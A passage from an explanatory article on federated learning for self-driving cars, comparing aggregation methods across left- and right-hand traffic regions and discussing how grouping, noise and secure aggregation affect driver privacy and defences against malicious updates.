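| Federated averaging | 7.05 | 58.54 |
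| FedE2E | 55.85 | 60.35 |
| Central training, for comparison | 63.30 | 63.30 |

Agreement contributed little to this result. Without it, the score after one round was 54.46, whereas removing feature alignment lowered the score to 50.80. The minimum share would give a British teacher some influence among French ones, but the test included no town with left-hand traffic, so it's unclear how that influence would affect the new model.

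Companies already train across borders in this way. NVIDIA's *Federated Learning in Autonomous Vehicles Using Cross-Border Training* (2024) describes a system that had been running for more than a year and had about 30 data scientists using it. NVIDIA says that rules on moving data between countries make central training difficult. The system's participants are large sites, not single cars, and they pass the model from one to the next instead of averaging. NVIDIA (2024) also mentions training on Chinese and American sensor data together.

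With so few participants, the operator already knows which country each update comes from. Passing the model from site to site could cause the forgetting described earlier, because the last site to train has the most recent influence. Traffic drives on the right in both China and the United States, so combining their data doesn't test what happens when the side changes.

### What grouping reveals about drivers

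Sorting cars by traffic regime reveals something about where they have been. The choice between a left-hand and a right-hand model is a single bit of information, but if a car registered in Lyon uses the left-hand model, it has been abroad. If the operator has a separate model for each city, the choices over several months roughly show which cities the car has visited and in what order.

Withholding exact positions doesn't fully protect privacy. In Badu-Marfo and colleagues' design, vehicles send no satellite positions, but the system still lists the vehicles in each roadside unit's area. FedCKA reveals which layers each participant keeps private, and Verhoog and colleagues note that it offers no formal privacy guarantee.

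Valadi and colleagues warn that model updates can also compromise drivers' privacy, because others may be able to reconstruct parts of the training data from them. A common protection limits the size of each update and adds random noise, but the noise makes honest updates differ more from one another, so outliers are harder to find. In one of their tests with this protection and 10% malicious participants, multi-Krum did worse than plain averaging. They think the malicious updates looked typical, so when multi-Krum discarded half of all updates, a larger share of those left were malicious.

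Secure aggregation gives stronger protection by using cryptography to let the server see only the sum of many updates. It can also hide which group a car belongs to. Each car sends one update for the left-hand model and one for the right-hand model, filling the one it doesn't need with zeros. The server adds up each set without learning which cars sent zeros. This doubles the data each car sends, and each group needs many cars, because if a group has only one, the sum is that car's update.

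A server that sees only sums of updates can no longer take a median, run Krum or score each car's update on validation data. It can still test the new left-hand model on British roads and reject the whole round if the model has become worse, but it can't tell which car was responsible.
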